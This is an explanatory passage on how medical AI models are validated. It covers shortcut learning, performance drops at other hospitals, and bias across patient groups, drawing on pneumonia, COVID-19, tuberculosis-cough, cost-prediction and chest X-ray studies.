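A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether reading a model helps people find its errors. Researchers could plant false patterns in a set of records, train an additive model and a neural network on them, and ask doctors to find the faults. One group would see the additive model's graphs, and the other could only change the neural network's inputs and watch its output. The researchers should also count false alarms, because a doctor who can edit a model can delete something true that looks wrong. For example, a surgeon who believed in radical mastectomy might well have changed a model that found no benefit in it.

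Experiments can contribute less to the arguments about justification and responsibility. Surveys can show which reasons patients want and whether they understand them, but not whether a patient is entitled to a reason when the model giving the advice is more accurate than any doctor. The burden of proof is also partly a matter of values, so two hospitals could agree on every figure in the pneumonia studies and still choose different models. Rudin would require the developer to show that no readable model will do, while Durán and Jongsma would let doctors trust an opaque one if there is good evidence that it is reliable.

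## Laboratory tests of models at other hospitals

Most of the evidence that a medical model is reliable comes from tests on stored records, such as old scans or patient files, which are cheap and put no patient at risk. Models often do worse in external validation, which uses records from other hospitals, than they did at the hospital where they were developed. Sometimes these tests show that a model's earlier good results depended little on signs of the disease.

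This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Hospitals use different scanners, which can show the same lungs with a different brightness or texture. They also differ in case mix, meaning which patients they see and how ill those patients are. Labelling varies too. One hospital may label an X-ray as pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentions it as a possibility, while another does so only for firm findings, so the same output for the same image can be right at one hospital and wrong at the other.

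The most troublesome cause of failure is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain in the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a drain, which is much easier to spot than the collapse itself. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a network had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Patients without drains include those not yet diagnosed, who are the ones who need the model.

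A model can also keep its AUROC at a new hospital and still fail there. If a different scanner cuts every score by a third, the patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but a sick patient who would have scored 0.7 now scores about 0.47 and falls below a decision threshold of 0.5. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a case study of pneumonia in children, warns that a model can still rank patients well while its threshold leads to poor decisions.

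### Pneumonia on X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, knew of no earlier study that had checked whether neural networks for X-rays work on images from other hospitals. They collected 158,323 chest radiographs: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They reproduced CheXNet, a published pneumonia detector with about seven million parameters, and trained it on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They used the Indiana images only to test pneumonia detection.

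This gave five comparisons between internal and external validation:

| Training images | Internal AUROC | External test | External AUROC | Significant drop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai | 0.695 | Yes |
| NIH | 0.750 | Indiana | 0.725 | No |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH | 0.717 | Yes |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | Indiana | 0.756 | No |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | Indiana | 0.815 | Yes |

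The two results without a significant drop are weak evidence that the models generalise, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH model at Indiana runs from 0.644 to 0.807, which is consistent with either a large drop or a small gain.

The pooled model's internal AUROC of 0.931 is suspiciously high. When Zech and colleagues tested the same model on each hospital's images separately, its AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as for the single-hospital models. Pooling the data had therefore hardly improved the model's ability to distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it within either hospital. The model did better on the mixture because pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), so it could score well largely by identifying which hospital an image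 came from.

The paper's counts show how much this was worth. Of the 15,868 images with pneumonia at the two hospitals, 14,515 (91%) came from Mount Sinai. Of the 138,648 images without pneumonia, 110,767 (80%) came from NIH. Now take a rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. To find its AUROC, draw one image with pneumonia and one without:

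- The pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH in 0.91 × 0.80, or about 73%, of pairs. The rule ranks these correctly.
- Both images come from the same hospital in about 25% of pairs. The rule gives them equal scores, and a tie counts as half.
- The pneumonia image comes from NIH and the other from Mount Sinai in about 2% of pairs, which the rule gets wrong.

The AUROC is 0.73 + 0.25 ÷ 2, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they ran such a rule on their test images, a check they added after outside reviewers had read the analysis. The rule uses no information about the lungs, yet it scored higher than both networks trained and tested at a single hospital. A reader could not have learned this from the pooled figure of 0.931 alone.

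This can explain the pooled network's score only if the network can recognise the hospital from the image. To check, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the source. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%). Technicians place a metal token at the edge of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, and its style was one strong clue because it varied by hospital. But the network could also identify the hospital without the token. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Image processing or compression may have left traces across the whole picture, which blacking out one corner would not remove.

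Training a model for a single hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem. A network could tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department as a shortcut for predicting it. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand. The shortcut would have been easier to notice as a term named "scanner manufacturer" in an additive model, although opacity did not create it.

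### Changing only the prevalence

The five comparisons cannot separate the effect of shortcuts from the effects of other differences between the hospitals. Mount Sinai's images were mostly portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while Indiana's were all of outpatients. Mount Sinai's X-rays were also labelled by a looser standard than the other two used, with a program that counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility.

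Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial groups, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every group, but the researchers varied how the cases were split between the hospitals. They trained a network on each group and tested it on new patients from the same mixture and on the Indiana images.

| Prevalence at NIH | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Internal AUROC | AUROC in Indiana |
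|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When prevalence was equal, knowing the hospital did not help predict the disease, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on internal data. As the imbalance grew in either direction, the internal AUROC rose and the Indiana AUROC fell. The imbalance can explain the internal rise, since guessing by hospital alone would give an AUROC of about 0.76 in the most unbalanced groups.

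This is good evidence that a network will use the hospital as a shortcut when doing so improves its predictions, and that the shortcut raises its scores in internal validation. The evidence that the shortcut also reduced performance in Indiana is weaker. The significance tests only compare internal with external results within each group, and the confidence intervals for the Indiana results overlap (0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest result, 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced group). The order of the five results suggests that the shortcut did reduce performance, but 39 cases are too few to measure the effect well.

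The size of a drop can also be a poor guide to which model performs best at a new hospital. The model trained on both hospitals' full data had the largest drop in Indiana, from 0.931 to 0.815, but its AUROC there was still the highest of the three original models. A hospital in Indiana choosing among them should probably have picked that model, though the confidence intervals are wide here too.

The study provides less evidence about whether thresholds carry over, because it set a new one for each test set so that the model would catch at least 95% of cases. Even with these new thresholds, the Mount Sinai model's specificity was 43% at Mount Sinai and 9% in Indiana, so it would have flagged about nine in ten Indiana patients without pneumonia. The AUROC for the same comparison fell only from 0.802 to 0.756. The 9% is uncertain, since the threshold had to be low enough to catch 38 of the 39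 Indiana cases and one unusual image could have changed it substantially. Calibration also failed to carry over, and a doctor who took either model's predicted risks at face value at the other hospital would have been badly misled. A plot of observed rates against predicted risks should have a slope of 1, but the slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model at NIH and 10.4 for the NIH model at Mount Sinai.

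### COVID-19 detectors

Two years later, the pandemic made shortcuts very easy for models to learn. Researchers wanted to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays but had few images of it. Several well-cited groups took their positive images from an online collection of pictures from journal articles and websites, and their negative images from the NIH collection, which predates the disease. Any visible difference between the two sources therefore predicted COVID-19 perfectly. Some standard corrections fail when source and disease coincide this completely, because a method that removed all trace of the source would also remove the signal of the disease.

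DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (journal version 2021), rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive and 112,120 negative images, and used images from the region around Valencia in Spain as an external test. In a later version of the paper, included in the doctoral thesis *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) reports that the network had an AUROC of 0.992 on held-out images from its own sources and 0.76 on the Spanish ones. A network trained on the Spanish images and tested on the original set did no better, with 0.995 internally and 0.70 externally. The researchers had expected images from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts, so this surprised them. But the Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, over different periods.

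The university's announcement, Allen School (2021), reported that accuracy "was reduced by half", which is easy to misread. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and the network's margin above chance fell by about half, from 0.492 to 0.26. The AUROC itself fell by less than a quarter.

To find out which parts of the X-rays the network was using, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, heatmaps that mark the regions of an image said to have influenced the model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left–right markers, the corners of the image and the patient's shoulders. Highlighting is only weak evidence that the network relied on a region, so the researchers edited the images. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the change in the output. For the negative image, the log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which takes the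 predicted probability from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size 1,000 times seldom had as large an effect. For the positive image, the log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of nearly 99%, so the network must also have relied on other features of that image. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the predicted probability. The researchers repeated both edits on a random sample of X-rays and found the same pattern.

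The researchers also tested other explanations for the drop. The task itself might have changed, because pictures in journal articles probably show unusually clear cases, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the drop persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. It also persisted in all ten network designs they tried, including three built specially for COVID-19, and when they used a simpler final model, a logistic regression on features from a network.

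Cropping each image to its central 75%, which removed the written markers, did not help either. DeGrave suspects that the network relied on other shortcuts instead, such as the size of the lungs in the frame. The researchers got the best results by assembling positive and negative images from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. A network trained on these reached 0.80 on the external test, up from 0.70, with about a twentieth as many images. This suggests that a small, well-matched collection can be more useful to hospitals than a huge one combined from different sources.

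DeGrave and colleagues also found that external validation can miss shortcuts that work in both datasets. In both, men made up a larger share of the COVID-19 patients, and networks can recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray very accurately, including on images from new hospitals. A COVID-19 detector could therefore gain accuracy from sex at both sites, and the external test would not distinguish this from recognising the disease. Some aspects of how patients stood or lay could have the same effect. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease. The marker swaps support the claim that the models used other cues, but nobody directly measured how much of the performance came from signs of the disease.

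According to the Allen School announcement, DeGrave thought clinical use of these detectors was "rare or nonexistent" because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one system had gone to several hospitals, but it was unclear whether any of them used it in patient care or only for research.

### Tuberculosis from the sound of a cough

These X-ray studies are several years old, and developers have known about shortcuts ever since, but a 2026 study of cough recordings suggests that the problem persists. Tuberculosis killed 1.23 million people in 2024, often in places where laboratory tests are hard to get, so a phone that could identify likely cases from their coughs would be valuable. Early studies of this approach reported AUROCs of around 0.95, but nearly all used small private datasets and had no external test.

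Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, trained models on three public collections of coughs, from Zambia, Nairobi and seven countries in Asia and Africa (CODA), and tested each model on the collections it was not trained on. The best network, trained on the Zambian coughs, had an internal AUROC of 0.76. It reached 0.74 on coughs produced on request in Nairobi, but only 0.63 on spontaneous coughs from the same people and 0.58 on CODA. The networks trained on the other collections scored below 0.6 on external data. Simpler methods such as logistic regression and random forests, applied to measured features of the sound, transferred no better.

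CODA had the same problem as the pooled X-rays, because both the phones and the tuberculosis rate varied between countries. Zhang and colleagues closely reproduced the winning entry from a public competition on this dataset and compared its average prediction in each country with the country's tuberculosis rate. Among people without tuberculosis, the average prediction was twelve points higher for every ten percentage points in the country's rate. A single threshold would therefore flag nearly everyone in a high-rate country and nearly nobody in a low-rate one, regardless of how their coughs sounded. The country rates accounted for 95% of the variation in those averages, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because there were at most seven countries. In a more cautious version, which balanced the training data by country and discarded the highest frequencies, the twelve-point difference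 fell to about three.

The Zambian data allowed a cleaner test of the effect of equipment, because the researchers had recorded many participants on several devices at once. Models generally did worse on a device they had not been trained on, even though the patients and clinics were the same. Three networks, each trained on recordings from a different phone, had AUROCs of 0.675, 0.655 and 0.725 when tested on recordings from a professional recorder. A network trained on all three phones reached 0.732. This was clearly better than the average for a single phone but barely better than the best one, so a developer might do nearly as well by choosing the right phone.

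Zhang and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to nine facts about each patient, including age, HIV status, fever and weight loss, without using any sound. Trained in Zambia, it scored 0.75 there, 0.65 in Nairobi and 0.66 on CODA. They infer that differences between the patients cannot fully explain why the cough models failed, because this model was tested on the same patients and its performance was steadier. The inference is reasonable, though a fall of 0.10 is still considerable. The fall also shows that a model anyone can read may lose accuracy at a new site.

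### Methods for removing shortcuts

If developers know what the shortcut is, they can try to train it out. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared ways of doing this on medical images in which the disease was deliberately linked to another feature. In one task, networks had to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, and 95% of the training images came from either men with fluid or women without it. In another, networks looked for drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans where an artificial image filter nearly always accompanied the disease. The researchers tested each network on ordinary images and on a set with the link reversed, so that most patients with fluid, for example, were women.

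The simplest remedy is rebalancing, which shows the network the rare combinations more often during training. A more elaborate one, called disentanglement, splits the network's internal summary of an image into two parts, uses one to predict the disease and the other to predict the shortcut, and penalises any statistical dependence between them:

training loss = prediction errors + λ × dependence between the two parts

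The number λ sets how heavily dependence counts. Distance correlation is one measure of dependence, and it is zero only when the two parts are independent. Adversarial training instead adds a second classifier that tries to recover the shortcut from the network's summary, and trains the network to defeat it. Some of the AUROCs were:

| Training method | Lung fluid, ordinary | Lung fluid, reversed | Drusen, ordinary | Drusen, reversed |
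|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Without correction, the lung network did slightly worse than chance once the link with sex reversed. The drop from 0.99 to 0.74 on the eye scans is perhaps more worrying, since the ordinary test did not reveal it. Rebalancing combined with distance correlation was the most consistent method across the study's datasets. On the chest X-rays, though, nearly all the benefit came from rebalancing, which needs no new mathematics. Adding distance correlation there separated information about sex from information about disease more cleanly. A simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the disease part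 of the network 67% of the time after rebalancing alone and 54% of the time after both corrections, where chance is 50%.

These methods all require someone to have identified the shortcut and labelled it in the training images. Müller and Berens treated one known shortcut at a time and acknowledge that a network may switch to another, as DeGrave's cropping experiment suggested. Zhang and colleagues found that established methods for making models robust to new sites gave no consistent improvement on cough data, where country, device and disease rate were confounded. The methods therefore work best on problems that developers already understand, and a hospital buying a finished model can't assume that its developers found every problem.

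### Does a drop mean that the model is faulty?

Some models do perform well at outside sites. Zech and colleagues mention a system for eye disease whose AUROC there ranged from 0.889 to 0.983, and even the lower figure would be respectable for many tasks. They add that a model can perform better at an outside site than at its original one, for example if the new test set contains only clear cases that a doctor has labelled by hand. So an external AUROC depends partly on how hard the new patients are to classify.

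Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, tried to separate the two. They used records of 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter, 3.3% of whom died within 30 days. They tested a logistic regression on each hospital after training it on the other four. They measured errors with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival), so lower is better.

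At four of the five hospitals, the model performed worse than it had in internal testing. The researchers then gave more weight to outside patients who resembled the training patients, so that the two groups matched on the recorded characteristics. This shrank or closed the gap at three of the four hospitals, but most of it remained at the fourth. The main problem at those three hospitals was that the patients were different, although all four results would usually have been counted against the model.

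These gaps also call for caution because the Brier score depends on how many patients die. A model that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would score about 0.037 at the hospital with 3.9% mortality and 0.026 at the one with 2.7%, although it would be equally uninformative at both. Weighting can only adjust for what the registry records, so the gap that remained at one hospital might come from a faulty model or from an unrecorded difference between patients.

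Azizmalayeri and colleagues emphasise that whether a difference in patients excuses a model's poor results depends on where the model will be used. If it will stay at the hospitals that supplied the training data, poor results on unfamiliar patients elsewhere matter less, and software can flag the occasional unusual case. But a new hospital has to treat those unfamiliar patients, so its doctors would gain little from hearing that the model was sound in principle. The researchers found markedly larger errors in patients unlike the training group at all five hospitals, and at three of them such patients made up a substantial share of the total.

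Case mix also cannot explain why the COVID-19 detectors' output shifted when a marker in the corner of an X-ray was changed, because the patient was the same. Editing images in this way, or comparing groups that differ in only one respect, as the pneumonia study did, gives much better evidence of a shortcut than a drop in AUROC. These tests also take more work, and most external validations go no further than the AUROC.

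### What stored records cannot show about care

A retrospective test compares a model's output with the medical record, which may be wrong. Mount Sinai's pneumonia labels came from a program trained on radiologists' reports, so the test measured agreement with what radiologists had written. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from symptoms and history as well as the X-ray, but the network had only the X-ray. A model can also perform well on average while failing for patients of a particular race, sex or skin tone.

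Some useless models would pass external validation. Hospitals everywhere put drains in collapsed lungs, so a network that detects drains rather than the collapse itself might do well in every such test. In an emergency department, it could miss patients who had not yet been treated. Zech and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Testing on more hospitals' archives would not solve the problem, because the archives would all reflect the same practice.

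No doctor in these studies saw a model's output before deciding what to do, so the results cannot show whether doctors would have believed a correct warning or acted on a false one, or whether treatment would have started sooner. Nor can they show how many alarms a ward would tolerate before ignoring them all, which has since become a practical concern with sepsis models. Zech and colleagues called for prospective tests at a variety of sites that measure how a model affects diagnosis. Until someone runs one, even the practical importance of a drop in performance is uncertain. Losing 0.05 of AUROC might not matter if the extra errors fall on patients whose illness is obvious to any doctor, but it could matter a great deal if they fall on patients doctors already tend to miss.

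## Tests of models on different patient groups

A single accuracy figure for a whole test set does not show which patients the model gets wrong. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, 900 in one group and 100 in another, and a model detects 95% of cases in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one. Its overall sensitivity is 91.5%, which many hospitals would accept, but it misses 45 patients in the larger group and 40 in the smaller one, where its miss rate is eight times as high.

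External validation at a hospital with the same mix of patients would again give a sensitivity of 91.5%. If the smaller group made up half the patients at the next hospital, sensitivity there would be 77.5%. Staff would probably say that the model had failed to generalise, even though it performed as well as before in each group. Reporting results by group would reveal the problem, but only with enough patients. A test with 100 sick patients would include about ten from the smaller group, and detecting six of those ten would be compatible with a true sensitivity from about 26% to 88%.

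Models can do worse in one group for at least three reasons, which can occur together and call for different remedies. The training data may contain too few patients from the group, in which case collecting data from more of them should help. The labels may reflect unequal care, for example because doctors diagnosed a disease less often in some of the people who had it, and more data labelled in the same way would repeat the mistake. The model may also use group membership as a shortcut, predicting disease partly from signs of a patient's age, sex or race.

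### Medical costs as a stand-in for illness

The best-known example of a misleading label comes from a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to details that outsiders rarely get, including the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the outcome it was built to predict. They compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

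The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, and White patients with the same score had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The disparity came from its label, the patient's total medical costs in the following year. Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of costs made Black patients look healthier than they were.

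The scores were roughly calibrated for costs in both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A hospital could therefore have checked calibration separately by race and found little wrong. An interpretable model might not have helped either, because an additive model trained on costs could have a sensible curve for every input and still contain the same bias. To find the bias, someone had to ask what the model was predicting, and a vendor can answer that even for a neural network.

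Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their labels, and looked at the patients each model placed in its top 3%:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

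Training the model to predict illness instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among the patients it selected. Those patients accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending, which matters to an insurer that runs the programme partly to save money.

The paper's most prominent estimate is that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was meant to predict, so a real model would probably produce a smaller increase. Even a count of recorded illnesses may understate the needs of people who seldom see a doctor.

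The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A trial version with a label that combined health and costs cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Choosing a different label can also help with images. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* cites a network that learned to predict patients' own experience of pain from knee X-rays. This offered a way to reduce otherwise unexplained racial disparities in pain.

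Doctors did little to correct the original scores. They reviewed patients above the 55th percentile and could consider them for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the sickest patients at each score would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors were not solely responsible. Participants in Ipsos MORI's workshops had insisted that a human doctor make the final decision, but that safeguard made little difference here.

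### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, looked for a similar problem in 707,626 X-rays from hospitals in Boston and Stanford and from the NIH Clinical Center. They trained networks on each collection and all three together. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with a labelled disease whom the network marked "no finding". This mistake would send a sick person to the back of the queue in a system that decides which patients a doctor sees first.

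The networks had average AUROCs between 0.805 and 0.859, at or near the best published results. In the Boston data, they underdiagnosed women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients on Medicaid (American public insurance mainly for people on low incomes) more often than others. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, it was higher for Hispanic women than for white women. In the Stanford data, the networks also underdiagnosed women and younger patients more often. In the NIH data, underdiagnosis was most common in men and people over 80, but the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying, and few of its test images came from that age group.

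Women made up 48% of the Boston images, so a shortage of training cases cannot easily explain the result for them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues think the disparities probably come from the data, and cite evidence that doctors also underdiagnose some of the same groups. For example, chronic lung disease goes undiagnosed more often in Black patients than white patients. As at Mount Sinai, the labels came from software that read radiologists' reports, so a network that found a disease the radiologist had missed would be marked wrong. Nobody had checked how well the software worked for each group.

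The groups whose disease was missed more often also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks were biased towards calling these patients healthy, since a network that was only less accurate for them should make more errors of both kinds. But a single decision threshold can produce the same pattern when disease is rarer in one group. Suppose that 5% of younger patients are ill, and that a model detects 60% of them and correctly clears 96% of the healthy ones. Per 1,000 younger patients, it misses 20 who are ill and correctly clears 912 who are healthy, so about 2% of its all-clears are wrong. If half of older patients are ill, and the model detects 90% of them and clears 80% of the healthy ones, about 11% of its all-clears for older patients are wrong, even though it misses a smaller share of their disease.

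The model misses sick younger patients four times as often, but an all-clear is more likely to be correct for a younger patient. The study found a similar pattern, with "no finding" more reliable for women and younger patients. When disease rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can equalise missed disease, false alarms and the reliability of an all-clear at once. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues give priority to missed disease, which is reasonable for a triage system because delay harms patients who are ill.

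A hospital could easily equalise underdiagnosis by setting a separate threshold for each group, but false alarms might then differ widely, and staff would need to know every patient's group. Thresholds for small groups would also be unreliable. Equalising both underdiagnosis and false alarms can mean deliberately making the model worse for some patients, and it is unclear why they should accept that.

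### Can a network recognise race?

A network can use race as a shortcut only if it can detect race in the image, which radiologists generally believed was almost impossible. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. On chest X-rays, the AUROC was 0.94 to 0.99 in internal validation and 0.96 to 0.98 at other institutions. On mammograms, it was 0.81.

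The obvious explanations did not account for this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, diagnoses at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build 0.65. One-ninth of an X-ray was usually almost as informative as the whole. The networks even performed well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. However, the AUROC fell to 0.75 after training on data in which diseases were equally distributed, so differences in disease may contribute more than the other checks suggest.

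*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were weaker and transferred poorly. The race predictions seemed to rely on other characteristics that happened to differ between racial groups. The X-ray finding may therefore not extend to every kind of image.

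Recognising race is also different from using it to diagnose disease. Gichoya and colleagues state that they established no new disparities in performance, but they also write that models "appear to make use of this capability", which their experiments did not test. Their concern about oversight has better grounds, because a doctor who cannot see the cue is unlikely to notice a model using it, and the team's saliency maps did not identify any region that consistently mattered. Gichoya told Emory University (2022) that radiologists would not be able to tell if a model relied on race and made race-specific errors.

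### Corrections that fail at the next hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether this hidden information was linked to unequal errors. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, varying the disease, the patient characteristic, the training method and its settings. They froze each network and trained a simple classifier to recover patients' age, sex or race from its internal features. Networks that encoded more of this information tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for age in networks predicting "no finding", and 0.71 for race in networks detecting fluid around the lungs. Some gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

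These correlations are consistent with shortcuts but do not prove them, since a network can encode information without using it. Swapping the markers on COVID-19 X-rays gave more direct evidence, but there is no obvious equivalent for race because nobody knows which features to edit.

On other Boston patients, the corrections generally worked. Ordinary networks trained to detect an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by about 20 points between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80. Adversarial training closed this gap with little loss of AUROC, as did a method that gives more weight to groups with high error rates. Simple rebalancing sometimes narrowed the gaps. Leo Anthony Celi, who worked on the race-recognition study, had already warned in MIT's *Artificial intelligence predicts patients' race from their medical images* that more representative data "is not a panacea". One drawback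 of the corrections was that networks with more equal error rates for "no finding" tended to have less equal calibration.

Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections. Networks with high AUROCs in Boston usually had high AUROCs on the new X-rays too, but a small gap between patient groups in Boston did not reliably predict a small gap elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the new sites, and in three more the relationship was weak. In the other eight, the relationship was positive and at least moderately strong, and it was almost perfect for age in networks detecting fluid around the lungs.

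One network trained at Stanford underdiagnosed men and women about equally there. In Boston, its underdiagnosis rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A hospital that relied on the developer's fairness results would not have known to expect this gap.

Developers may be able to choose better models without data from the new site. On average, the networks whose features contained the least information about a patient's group had smaller gaps between groups at other sites than the networks with the smallest gaps in Boston. But only the Boston and Stanford collections recorded race, so the evidence on whether fairness by race transfers comes from two American hospitals.

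### Foundation models, radiologists and other countries

Newer systems often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. CheXzero, for example, learned from the Boston X-rays and the accompanying radiologists' reports, without separate disease labels. In principle this could avoid some labelling bias, though doctors still wrote the reports. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 X-rays from Stanford. Its AUROC was between 0.917 and 0.938 for three findings, and it was about as accurate as the radiologists or better. But its rate of missed disease varied more by sex, age and race than theirs did.

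The paper's statistics overstate the evidence on race. If Black patients were as common in the test set as in the whole Stanford collection, only about 36 of the 666 test images were theirs, and fewer still showed any given finding. The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁹² for the racial gap in one finding, which is not credible with so few patients. The value probably comes from treating 1,000 random resamplings of the same images as new data.

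Training CheXzero without disease labels did not reliably make it fairer than an ordinary network trained on labels. Its gaps between patient groups were smaller on Boston images but generally larger on images from elsewhere. At a hospital in Spain, the gap between men and women exceeded five points for 31 of the 48 findings examined.

Yang, Liu and colleagues also found disparities in 5,323 X-rays from two major hospitals in Vietnam. The X-rays are a useful test of whether a model from a richer country works in a poorer one, but large hospitals in Hanoi may have little in common with a rural clinic. The patients also differed in age, since about a quarter of the Vietnamese images came from people under 18 and none of the Boston images did. Developing a model in a poorer country might not solve the problem, because the cough models trained in Zambia did worse on some recordings from Nairobi.

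### Skin cancer and unusual cases

A model can also perform poorly for patients because of the condition they have, regardless of their demographic group. Rikhye et al. (2024), a team from Google and Stanford, studied why models that classify skin conditions from photographs do worse in new settings. They attributed the drop in performance mainly to differences in which conditions patients had, rather than to demographics or how the photographs were taken. Balancing the training data by age, sex and skin tone would not correct for differences in conditions.

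Julien Anriot, Luc Thomas and colleagues included rare and atypical cases in *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (2026). They compared three AI systems with 652 doctors, whose experience ranged from less than a year to more than ten years. The study's 1,117 cases combined ordinary and magnified images of the skin with the patient's history and demographic details (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). A modern foundation model did better than the less experienced doctors but did not match expert dermatologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*.

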